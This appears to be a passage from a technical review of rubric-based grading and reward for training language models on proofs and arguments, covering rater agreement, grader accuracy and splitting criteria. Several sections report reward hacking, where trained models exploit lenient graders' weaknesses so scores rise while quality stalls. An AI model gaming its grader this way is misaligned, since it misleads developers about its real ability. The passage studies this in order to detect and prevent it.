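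On the seven tasks where people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and was 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the values were 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The models also had trouble with the same texts that people did. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they disagreed.

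Clearer instructions helped people and most models. For one task on references to an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, so a revision that helps people can hurt a small grader.

The three people were the researchers, who deliberately worked without training or discussion. A trained team would probably have agreed more, and the models might then have fallen behind.

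In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the conversations on 21 aspects of empathy. Agreement between experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. On aspects where the experts agreed more with each other, they also tended to agree more with the model (a correlation of 0.67 between the kappas), but the relationship was much weaker for agreement between experts and crowd workers (0.17). The experts agreed well on visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), and poorly on whether a reply showed understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29).

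The correlation of 0.67 is based on only 21 aspects, so its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.85. The model's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with each other. But this comparison favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three expert ratings, which contains less random error than any one expert's rating.

Skewed labels may also explain part of the pattern in both studies, because they lower kappa and alpha for any raters. In four of the political science tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 although people agreed on more than 85% of the texts. A model with a constant error rate would also have scored lower on these tasks. Skew is less of a concern in the experiment with clearer instructions because the texts stayed the same.

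### Graders of proofs

Labelling political speeches and supportive messages doesn't require anyone to check a chain of reasoning. For proofs, human agreement is a weaker guide, because much depends on which model does the grading. Ma and colleagues had six models score the olympiad proofs that their experts had already scored from 0 to 7. The table shows how often four of the models came within one point of the expert score:

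| Grader | Problem and proof only | With the marking scheme | With the marking scheme and a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 49.5% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

The experts came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That figure is the same whichever model does the grading, so a developer could not have used it to predict that o3 would apply the marking schemes fairly well and GPT-4o badly. Even with the marking scheme, GPT-4o scored proofs a full point too high on average.

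The best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 the marking scheme and a reference solution, runs it five times and takes the median score. It is off by 0.93 points on average. To test whether this is accurate enough to be useful, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, let a grader pick the best of the 16, and checked the expert score of its choice. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62. The choices of a simple grader that only labels proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

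People agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on how many points it deserves, but here the finer scale was far more useful. If a yes-or-no grader accepts five of 16 proofs, its labels don't show which of the five is best, and if it rejects all 16, a nearly complete proof gets the same label as a worthless one. An agreement test can therefore favour a coarse rubric that works poorly for selecting answers.

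Ma and colleagues also had o3 choose proofs by comparing them in pairs, in either a knockout or a round robin. Both methods beat picking at random, but neither matched ProofGrader. The researchers conclude that a strong scorer with detailed context matters more than repeated comparisons. The test covered only 29 problems, and o3 both wrote and graded all the proofs.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports apparently much better results for ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on a basic problem set and 0.93 on an advanced one. But each data point is one model's average over 30 problems, so errors on single proofs largely cancel out. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced set was 0.87.

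Results for single proofs are much weaker. Luong and colleagues collected 1,000 human-graded proofs and asked models to sort them into four categories without a reference solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54% of the time. The categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would give 25%, and kappa is about 0.39. The missing reference solution explains only some of the gap, because they found that even ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional proofs. Such errors matter in training because each reward depends on the score of an individual answer, whereas a developer ranking models can rely on averages.

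Even cheap models can do better than this on single proofs when they are given a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used the same 1,000 proofs and counted a score of at least 6 out of 7 as a pass. The best of three inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of 0.72. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B also reached 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.68 at about 100 times the cost, although Grayzel warns that the sample is too small to rank them. An automatic grader can therefore meet the usual threshold for agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts.

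### Why a good kappa can still be a poor reward

Kappa doesn't show how many of the accepted proofs are valid, which is what matters to a developer who trains a model on them. If a share $\pi$ of the sampled proofs is valid and the grader is right with probability $a$ on valid and invalid proofs alike, then

$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

If two graders each err on 8.2% of valid proofs and 8.2% of invalid ones, and their errors are independent, they would have a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced set. Suppose one of them grades a model's 1,000 proofs of hard problems, of which only 100 are valid. It would accept about 92 of the valid proofs and 74 of the 900 invalid ones, so only about 55% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

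| Share of sampled proofs that are valid | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 10% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. Developers often want to train on problems the model usually fails, because it has the most to learn from them, but accepted proofs are least trustworthy on these problems. If only 10% of all proofs are valid, the grader can accept no more than about 1.1% of the invalid ones for 90% of accepted proofs to be valid.

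Grayzel's results show how little kappa reveals about this. He combined the three cheap models in two ways, accepting a proof either when all three passed it or when at least two did. People had passed 34% of the proofs. From his figures, the unanimous rule accepts 6.8% of the proofs that people failed, and the majority rule accepts 16.2%. The last column assumes that these rates would stay the same on a harder set:

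| Rule | Kappa with human verdicts | Good proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that people had passed | The same share if people passed only 10% of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 0.725 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 56% |
| At least two pass | 0.711 | 91.2% | 74.4% | 38% |

Both rules have kappas above a threshold of 0.7, and the two values are almost identical. But on the original set, about one in seven proofs accepted by the unanimous rule is bad, compared with one in four under the majority rule. Grayzel recommends the unanimous rule when accepting a bad proof would be especially harmful. He had also predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with people most often on 600 proofs he had set aside, but it only tied with the other ways of combining the models.

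### How training changes the grader's error rate

In reinforcement learning, as with training labels, a grader's random errors do less harm than its consistent ones. An invalid proof that the grader always accepts gets the same reward as a valid one. Suppose training eliminated the proofs that the grader rejects but left the mix of accepted proofs unchanged. The model from the previous example would then get a perfect score, but only 55% of its proofs would be valid, up from 10%.

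The mix of proofs usually changes too, because some kinds of accepted proof are easier to write than others. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of invalid proofs that name every step in the marking scheme but support the hardest one only with examples. These proofs earn 0.60 on average, while honest attempts at the hard problems earn only about 0.17 because they usually fail. If 2% of outputs use this style at first, an agreement study of 100 proofs would include about two of them, and the grader's overall error rate would be about 9%. Once training has raised that share to half, the error rate is 34%. The grader and the rubric haven't changed, but the original agreement figure was measured on a mix of proofs that the model no longer produces.

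Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without a matching gain in the quality the score is meant to measure. ProofGrader has weaknesses that could allow this. When Ma and colleagues inspected its largest errors, they found that it gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when central claims were false. Choosing the best of 16 proofs gives little opportunity to exploit these weaknesses, but a training run repeatedly rewards proofs that do.

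### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o mini gave the rewards in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B gave them in others, with everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied rewards.

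The researchers tracked new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
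| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in the medical runs. On HealthBench, a separate set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

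An agreement test before training would have distinguished the two graders. Given the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues report, GPT-4o mini's kappa with the panel was at most 0.66 in medicine and 0.53 in science. GPT-OSS-120B's was above 0.7 if the panel marked between 20% and 80% of the criteria as met. This is good evidence for testing agreement, but the test has to include the model that will give the rewards, because even perfect agreement between two people on these rubrics would not have shown how well GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel.

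The high starting values are partly a selection effect. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited only about 5% of all medical criteria, but at least 15% of its new credits were wrong. If an answer changes little between two checkpoints but its mark switches from unmet to met, the criterion is probably borderline or the grader made a mistake. The rise from 39% to 65% is therefore the clearest sign of reward hacking, rather than the starting value of 39%.

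Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader assumed something the answer left unstated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. For example, one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical criteria requires an answer to explain that doctors initially correct severe acidosis only partly, to avoid complications. An answer that recommends the right dose without this explanation should fail, but a lenient grader might assume the explanation and give credit.

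GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same and barely changed during training. The model being trained seems to have exploited weaknesses the grader had from the start, so a developer could look for them in advance by testing the grader on criteria with several parts and on answers that only touch on the right topic.

The panel is itself only a stand-in for people. Its members agreed with human graders in medicine and science at a macro-F1 of 79.4% to 81.3%. Macro-F1 averages a grader's performance on met and unmet criteria, and when the grader and the person mark equally many criteria as met, it converts exactly to kappa:

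$$\kappa=2\times\text{macro-F1}-1.$$

This gives a kappa of about 0.59 to 0.63. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's macro-F1 is in the range human experts reach with each other on HealthBench and PRBench, a similar benchmark of professional reasoning. If so, a strict threshold of 0.7 could rule out the experts as well as the models.

Each set of marks from the panel requires three calls to expensive models, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. It tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training reward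 gave no warning of that peak, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is not

The panel's preference still depended on whether it had the rubric when a better grader was used in training. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

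On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Model judges usually give longer answers higher scores, but here they scored the shorter ones higher overall, so that bias can't explain the result. No people took part in this comparison, however, and patients or doctors might give completeness more weight than the model judges did.

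The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers describe this as a correlation and did not train on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the weighting was the cause.

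Selecting criteria for high agreement could make the imbalance worse, because it favours whatever a grader can easily spot in an answer. Writing useful penalties is also hard. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria that described mistakes to avoid, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the models writing these criteria could not predict which mistakes would matter.

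### Training that worked despite low agreement

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which are at least as hard to judge for soundness as everyday arguments. Language models extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-30B, graded the plans during training. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

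Afterwards, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments overall and 72.5% on soundness, but in only 43.7% on how clear it was about execution and 36.4% on feasibility.

Three leading models followed the same guidelines as the experts, but their majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.30, which is about 65% agreement if the two labels are equally common. A weaker model supplied the training rewards, and it is unlikely to have matched the experts much better. Requiring a kappa of 0.7 would therefore probably have prevented a training run that experts judged a success. Training combines a very large number of grades, so a grader can be unreliable on individual plans and still move the model in a useful direction on average.

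The grader's consistent errors still affected training. After about step 120, its scores kept rising, but they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Plans picked up unnecessary detail, and Claude's scores for cost efficiency fell while the grader's rose. This matches the experts' complaint about feasibility. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, before the divergence, and had limited plans to 750 words because plans in early runs kept getting longer. The success therefore depended on outside checks as well as the rubric.

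A grader that is a copy of the trained model may also overrate that model's work. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average but was almost unbiased on o3's. DeepSeek R1 also overrated its own proofs, while o3 did not.

### Training on rubrics compared with overall scores and preferences

Comparing a trained model with its starting point doesn't show whether a different reward would have worked better. For that, a developer needs runs that differ only in the reward. Gunjal and colleagues come close to this. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

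| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when the grader and the rubric writer had no reference answer, and 4.2 points when they had one. A reference answer alone improved the overall score by 7.8 points, so much of the benefit of a good rubric may come from the expert knowledge in it. Whether a person wrote the rubric made no clear difference.

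HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which gives an advantage to models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, moreover, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and scored the results, and this is the grader whose rewards Mahmoud and colleagues found to be misleading. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is more trustworthy because a fixed answer key decides it, but it is also much smaller than the gain of up to 31% on HealthBench. (Both are relative to training on overall scores without a reference answer.)

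None of these runs used preference learning, since even the overall scores did not come from a model fitted to people's choices. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compares rubric scoring with preference learning more directly, and reaches the conclusion in its title. It tests instruction following, where many requirements are easy to check, so the result may not extend to judging whether an argument is sound.

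Preference reward models also suffer from reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the large model's score roughly follows

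$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. A larger $\beta$ brings the peak forward. Mahmoud and colleagues saw much the same rise and fall on HealthBench when GPT-4o mini graded by rubric.

A fair comparison would train models against each reward for the same amount of time and have people judge the results. Comparing a rubric's failures after a model has trained against it with a preference model's accuracy before any such training would make preferences look safer than they are, and the reverse comparison would favor rubrics.

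Gunjal, Goel, Mahmoud and their colleagues also did not choose criteria by how well people agreed on them. In all three projects, language models wrote most of the criteria. Goel and colleagues had a model filter theirs for quality and variety, and experts later rated 84% of them as necessary for a good plan, but people can still disagree about whether a plan meets a necessary criterion. To find out whether human agreement predicts a good reward, a developer would have to train one model on criteria with high agreement and another on criteria with low agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues instead kept the criteria fixed and changed the grader.

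## What can be done when a property falls short of the threshold?

When a property's kappa is below 0.7, a developer has several options besides switching to preferences. They can repair the criterion, split it into narrower questions and let a program check some of them, use preferences to find better criteria, or average over more raters. Which of these helps depends on why the raters disagreed.

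### Finding the cause

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study based on earlier research and on interviews with people who run annotation projects, sorts annotation problems by their source, because each source needs a different remedy. Applied to proofs and arguments, the main causes are:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A grader overlooks a gap in a proof | Feedback, a second reading or more raters |
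| Vague wording | Graders can't tell a "partial" lemma from a "flawed" one | A more precise criterion with examples |
| Missing information | A medical question omits the patient's age | A fuller question, or a different one |
| Missing expertise | A grader doesn't know a theorem that the proof cites | Specialist graders or a reference solution |
| Different standards | Two readers require different amounts of evidence | A choice of one standard, or a separate score for each |

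Rewriting a property is the obvious fix only when its wording is vague. If annotators hold different standards, rewriting can also settle the difference, but the developer is then choosing a standard rather than clarifying one. The study warns against treating all low agreement as error. Some project managers have rejected the work of large numbers of annotators because of low agreement, which can't help if the instructions were ambiguous.

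One way to separate careless errors from lasting differences is to have the same people rate the same texts again some weeks later. Suppose a rating is $X = T + D + E$, where $T$ is what all raters see in the text, $D$ is one rater's stable reading of it, and $E$ is a momentary error. If the three parts are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{between}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},\qquad r_{\text{repeat}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

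If reliability is 0.40 between raters and 0.85 for the same rater over time, stable differences between raters account for 45% of the variance and momentary errors for 15%. Even if the raters stopped making such errors, reliability between them would rise only to 0.40/0.85 = 0.47. The stable differences can come from vague wording, missing expertise or different values, so the developer also has to ask the raters for their reasons.

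Repeat ratings cost little but are rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a survey that found them in 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. Researchers also have not agreed on how long to wait between ratings, and raters who remember their earlier marks will look more consistent than they are.

Some disagreements arise because the form allows only one answer when more than one is right. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed the cases in which their labels differed. Before the review, they had chosen exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when both were right, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Allowing several answers would have avoided many of these apparent disagreements.

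In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), Rair, Goupil and colleagues had five language models apply nine yes-or-no criteria to 4,699 sentences from commercial documents. On the criterion about mandatory requirements, the models split three to two in 38.2% of the cases where at least one answered yes. The criterion didn't specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required, so a more precise definition could improve agreement.

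The other problem was that raters had to put each sentence into a single category. A sentence saying that a product is fast and feels intuitive fits both performance and user experience, so raters can agree on every criterion and still choose different labels. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two. That share is generous, since one vote out of five was enough to count a category as fitting, but five human experts also disagreed most often about the pair of categories that overlapped most. The task needs a rule for ties or permission to give two labels, because rewording the criteria would not fix this.

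### How much can review and rewriting achieve?

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, report a large rise in agreement between two rounds of rating. Three postgraduate students scored 3,000 reading-comprehension questions, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Alpha, first round | Alpha, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.226 | 0.427 |
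| Clarity | 0.375 | 0.576 |
| Conciseness | 0.515 | 0.755 |
| Relevance to the passage | 0.233 | 0.437 |
| Consistency with the passage | 0.181 | 0.445 |
| Answerability | 0.354 | 0.661 |
| Match with the given answer | 0.559 | 0.800 |

To raise agreement, the students rechecked suspicious scores. Fu and colleagues describe no change to the criteria. The students checked cases where identical questions had received different scores. Each student also reviewed any score they had given that was two points away from the score the other two shared. If the three had given 1, 2 and 3, they discussed the question.

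Having raters review the questions they disagree on can raise alpha quickly. Suppose three raters all give 85 questions a 3 and five questions a 1. On ten more questions, two raters give a 3 and one gives a 1. Alpha is 0.57. If the review changes five of those ten lone 1s to 3s, alpha rises to 0.73, although only five of 300 marks have changed. The review would miss any question to which all three raters gave the same wrong mark.

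The final scores may still be good. Two education experts checked 100 random samples and found over 96% of the scores accurate on every dimension, though most scores were 3, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. But the second-round values don't show how well new raters would agree using the same guidelines. The first-round values are a better guide to that, and none of them reaches 0.7.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians marked 34 criteria as met or unmet. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The criterion they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, and the paper concludes that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

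Those percentages make the wording look less important than it may be. Whether two physicians disagree about one case is a yes-or-no event, which is hard to predict even when the underlying rate is known. One of the estimates, 3.9% of the variance at an average disagreement rate of 22.7%, implies that the rates for different criteria have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.039\times0.227\times0.773}\approx0.083,$$

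or about eight percentage points. Some criteria are therefore clearly worse than others. Comparing existing criteria also can't reveal what a rewrite would achieve, because all 34 could have the same weakness.

Missing information was a clearer problem. When a medical question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20% to 39%. Real uncertainty in medicine made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01). Adding the missing facts to the question may therefore reduce disagreement more than rewriting the rubric would, although Borgohain and Mariathas compared existing questions and did not test such a change.

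When raters hold different standards, discussion may help them agree. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) tests separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement. It includes deliberation as a remedy for disagreement, but notes that its success can depend on how well participants argue and cooperate. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, recommends recording each legitimate reading instead of forcing a single label. A rubric can do this with a separate criterion for each reading, as *QEDBENCH* does with its two standards of proof, but the developer still has to decide which reading to reward.

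### Splitting soundness into smaller questions

The short post in favour of compulsory physical education rests on a death toll from inactivity and a rise in obesity. Instead of asking whether the argument is sound, a rubric could ask:

| Question | Possible mark | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of deaths supported? | No, the post gives no source | Someone with access to health statistics |
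| Is the rise in obesity supported? | Yes, by public health data | The same person |
| Do the premises show that people need more exercise? | Yes | A careful reader |
| Does it follow that schools should make physical education compulsory? | No, lessons might not make pupils more active | A careful reader, or a logic program once the assumptions are explicit |
| Does the post answer the objection that pupils can exercise outside school? | No | Anyone with the list of objections |

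The post meets two of the five criteria. Two graders who disagree about the total can now see whether they disagree about a statistic or an inference. If it is a statistic, they can look it up and record the answer for later graders. Someone first has to identify the premises, write out the steps and choose the objections before grading begins. If each grader does this separately, they may judge different arguments.

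Splitting a property into parts doesn't guarantee higher agreement. The experts who rated debate posts agreed less on two of the three parts of cogency than on the whole, and agreement among the raters of peer reviews was usually well below 0.7 even when they scored premises one by one. Agreement also varies with the type of question. In an analysis by Rao and Callison-Burch, disagreement affected 21.5% of judgments overall, 27.9% on criteria that called for critical analysis, and 14.8% on criteria that asked for a list, though there were only 27 judgments of the last kind. A criterion that asks whether a step follows still calls for critical analysis.

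Adding up the answers loses something as well. Suppose one post fails only the question about the final step, and another fails only the question about the objection. Both score 4 out of 5, but the first argument doesn't establish its conclusion, while the second may be perfectly sound. Soundness is all-or-nothing, so it is a product and not a sum:

$$\text{sound}=\prod_i p_i\prod_j s_j,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if premise $i$ is true and $s_j$ is 1 if step $j$ follows. A single 0 makes the product 0. The answer to the objection is not part of this definition, so it should have its own score. Graders can also check only whether a premise has support, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.

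Multiplying the marks makes the rubric much more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a grader answers each question correctly 92% of the time, independently. The grader will accept a sound argument with two premises and two steps 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of the time, and one with exactly one fault about 6% of the time. The same grader will accept a valid 20-step proof only 19% of the time. To accept 90% of valid 20-step proofs, the grader could err on only about 0.5% of steps.

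Another solution is to reward each step separately, so that the marks are never combined. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions by a small language model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct final answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right. Training with a single score for the whole solution rewards the wrong steps in the first group and penalizes the right steps in the second. Models trained with step-by-step rewards did better on six reasoning benchmarks, but this approach needs a reliable mark for every step.

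### Sending each criterion to a suitable checker

Once a property is split into parts, a program can check some of them. *Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 study of logical reasoning (not to be confused with Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*), uses five criteria. A program checks whether the final answer is correct, the format is right and each step is valid. The other two criteria, whether the answer uses the premises and whether the reasoning is complete, require judgment.

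The program checks each step with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. It gives Z3 the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the step is valid.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five versions of the reward and tested it on 166 hard problems. The version with separate criteria, each checked by a program, reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. It also beat the version that merged the same checks into one signal. But that gain over the baseline is only 11 problems. If the two models' results were independent, a 95% interval would run from about −4 to +17 points, so chance could explain the gain.

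Training also improved performance on the criteria that a program could check, but worsened it on those that need judgment. A developer who adds a formal check should therefore keep measuring the qualities that the check doesn't cover.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each criterion a tag that determines how it will be marked. If the tag names a verifier, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a fixed program compares it with the target. This model isn't shown the target, so it can't copy it. Otherwise, a language model judges the criterion and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

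They also forbid asking a model whether a complicated statement is correct, extracting the word "true" from its answer, and having a program confirm that the word is "true". The program would be checking only the model's opinion. For the polynomial proof, a program can check that the answer reduces the problem to n = k + 1, but a mark of "true" for "the last lemma is proved" would still be a judgment.

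The design also stops minor merits from making up for serious faults. Yu and colleagues label criteria as essential or additional. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum. If the last lemma is essential, the faulty polynomial proof gets 0 instead of 5/7. This rule fits the meaning of validity but, like a yes-or-no grader, gives no credit for a nearly complete proof.

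With three training sets, this method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points over rewards based only on program checks. The tasks involved images as well as text, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same benchmarks they report. The gains are consistent but modest, and they don't show how well the method would work for proofs or arguments.

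Written guidelines can allow a program to check more of a judgment. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines set out the steps from intermediate decisions to a final rating. Rule-based programs checked those decisions, and the models' F1, a measure of accuracy, was up to 6.5% higher than when models were rewarded only for the final rating. Nobody has written comparable rules for deciding when an everyday argument gives enough evidence.

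### What a formal check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. In the olympiad problem, every real factor of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. Suppose a translator mistakenly writes that every coefficient of such a factor is zero. If all the roots of P were real, P would have a real factor of degree k, whose leading coefficient cannot be zero. This contradiction proves the mistranslated theorem in two lines, and Lean would accept the proof even though it avoids the difficulty of the original problem.

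A mistranslation can also make a correct proof fail. Lean's mathematical library gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its degree are all zero. If the translation doesn't limit the condition to coefficients up to degree k, every polynomial satisfies it. The formal theorem is then false, so no correct proof of the original problem can be turned into a proof of it.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) allows for this second risk. It tests people's written derivations by translating them into logic, but doesn't assume that a failed check means the person's reasoning was wrong, partly because earlier work had found errors in the dataset's formal annotations. *VeriLogic* (2026), which rewards models for proofs that pass a checker, also notes that its checks don't independently verify every step written in ordinary language.

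Using several solvers doesn't prevent errors caused by mistranslation. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), replacing Z3 with any of three other proof tools left the verdicts on whole responses unchanged. This is good evidence that the solvers work, but if they all receive the same mistranslation, they will agree on an answer to the wrong question. GPT-5.5 also reviewed 2,000 steps in the study without seeing the solvers' verdicts, and it agreed with 1,952 of their 1,957 definite verdicts. The steps came from short logic problems, which are much easier to translate than research mathematics or political debate.

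*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checks to everyday language. A language model first adds the text's unstated assumptions, then translates each step into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. A step gets 1 for logic if Isabelle accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. If the translation isn't well-formed, the logic score is the model's average confidence in the words of the step. A separate score measures how closely the step's premises resemble those in the problem. The final answer counts for half of the total.

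The added assumptions raised the share of well-formed translations from 13.5% to 39.5%, and the share rose to 72.6% after the model repeatedly revised them in response to Isabelle's error messages. Much of the supposedly formal reward therefore came from the model's confidence, especially before revision.

The revisions can also change the argument. In one example, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the conclusion is that he is public speaking. Isabelle rejected the step when the model had assumed that anyone who gives a speech is speaking, and accepted it once the model assumed that a man who gives a speech is public speaking. That assumption is harmless, but the same method could make the post's argument on physical education valid by adding the premise "if inactivity kills people, schools should make physical education compulsory". The whole dispute would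 then be about that premise.

Even so, the reward worked better than the alternatives. Xu, Fei and colleagues used it to select training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the result with three other ways of selecting them:

| Reward used to select examples | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | Average accuracy without using known answers |
|---|---|---|
| LogicReward | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Model that scores each step | 66.0% | 62.3% |
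| The model's own confidence | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| Language model as judge | 60.2% | 59.6% |

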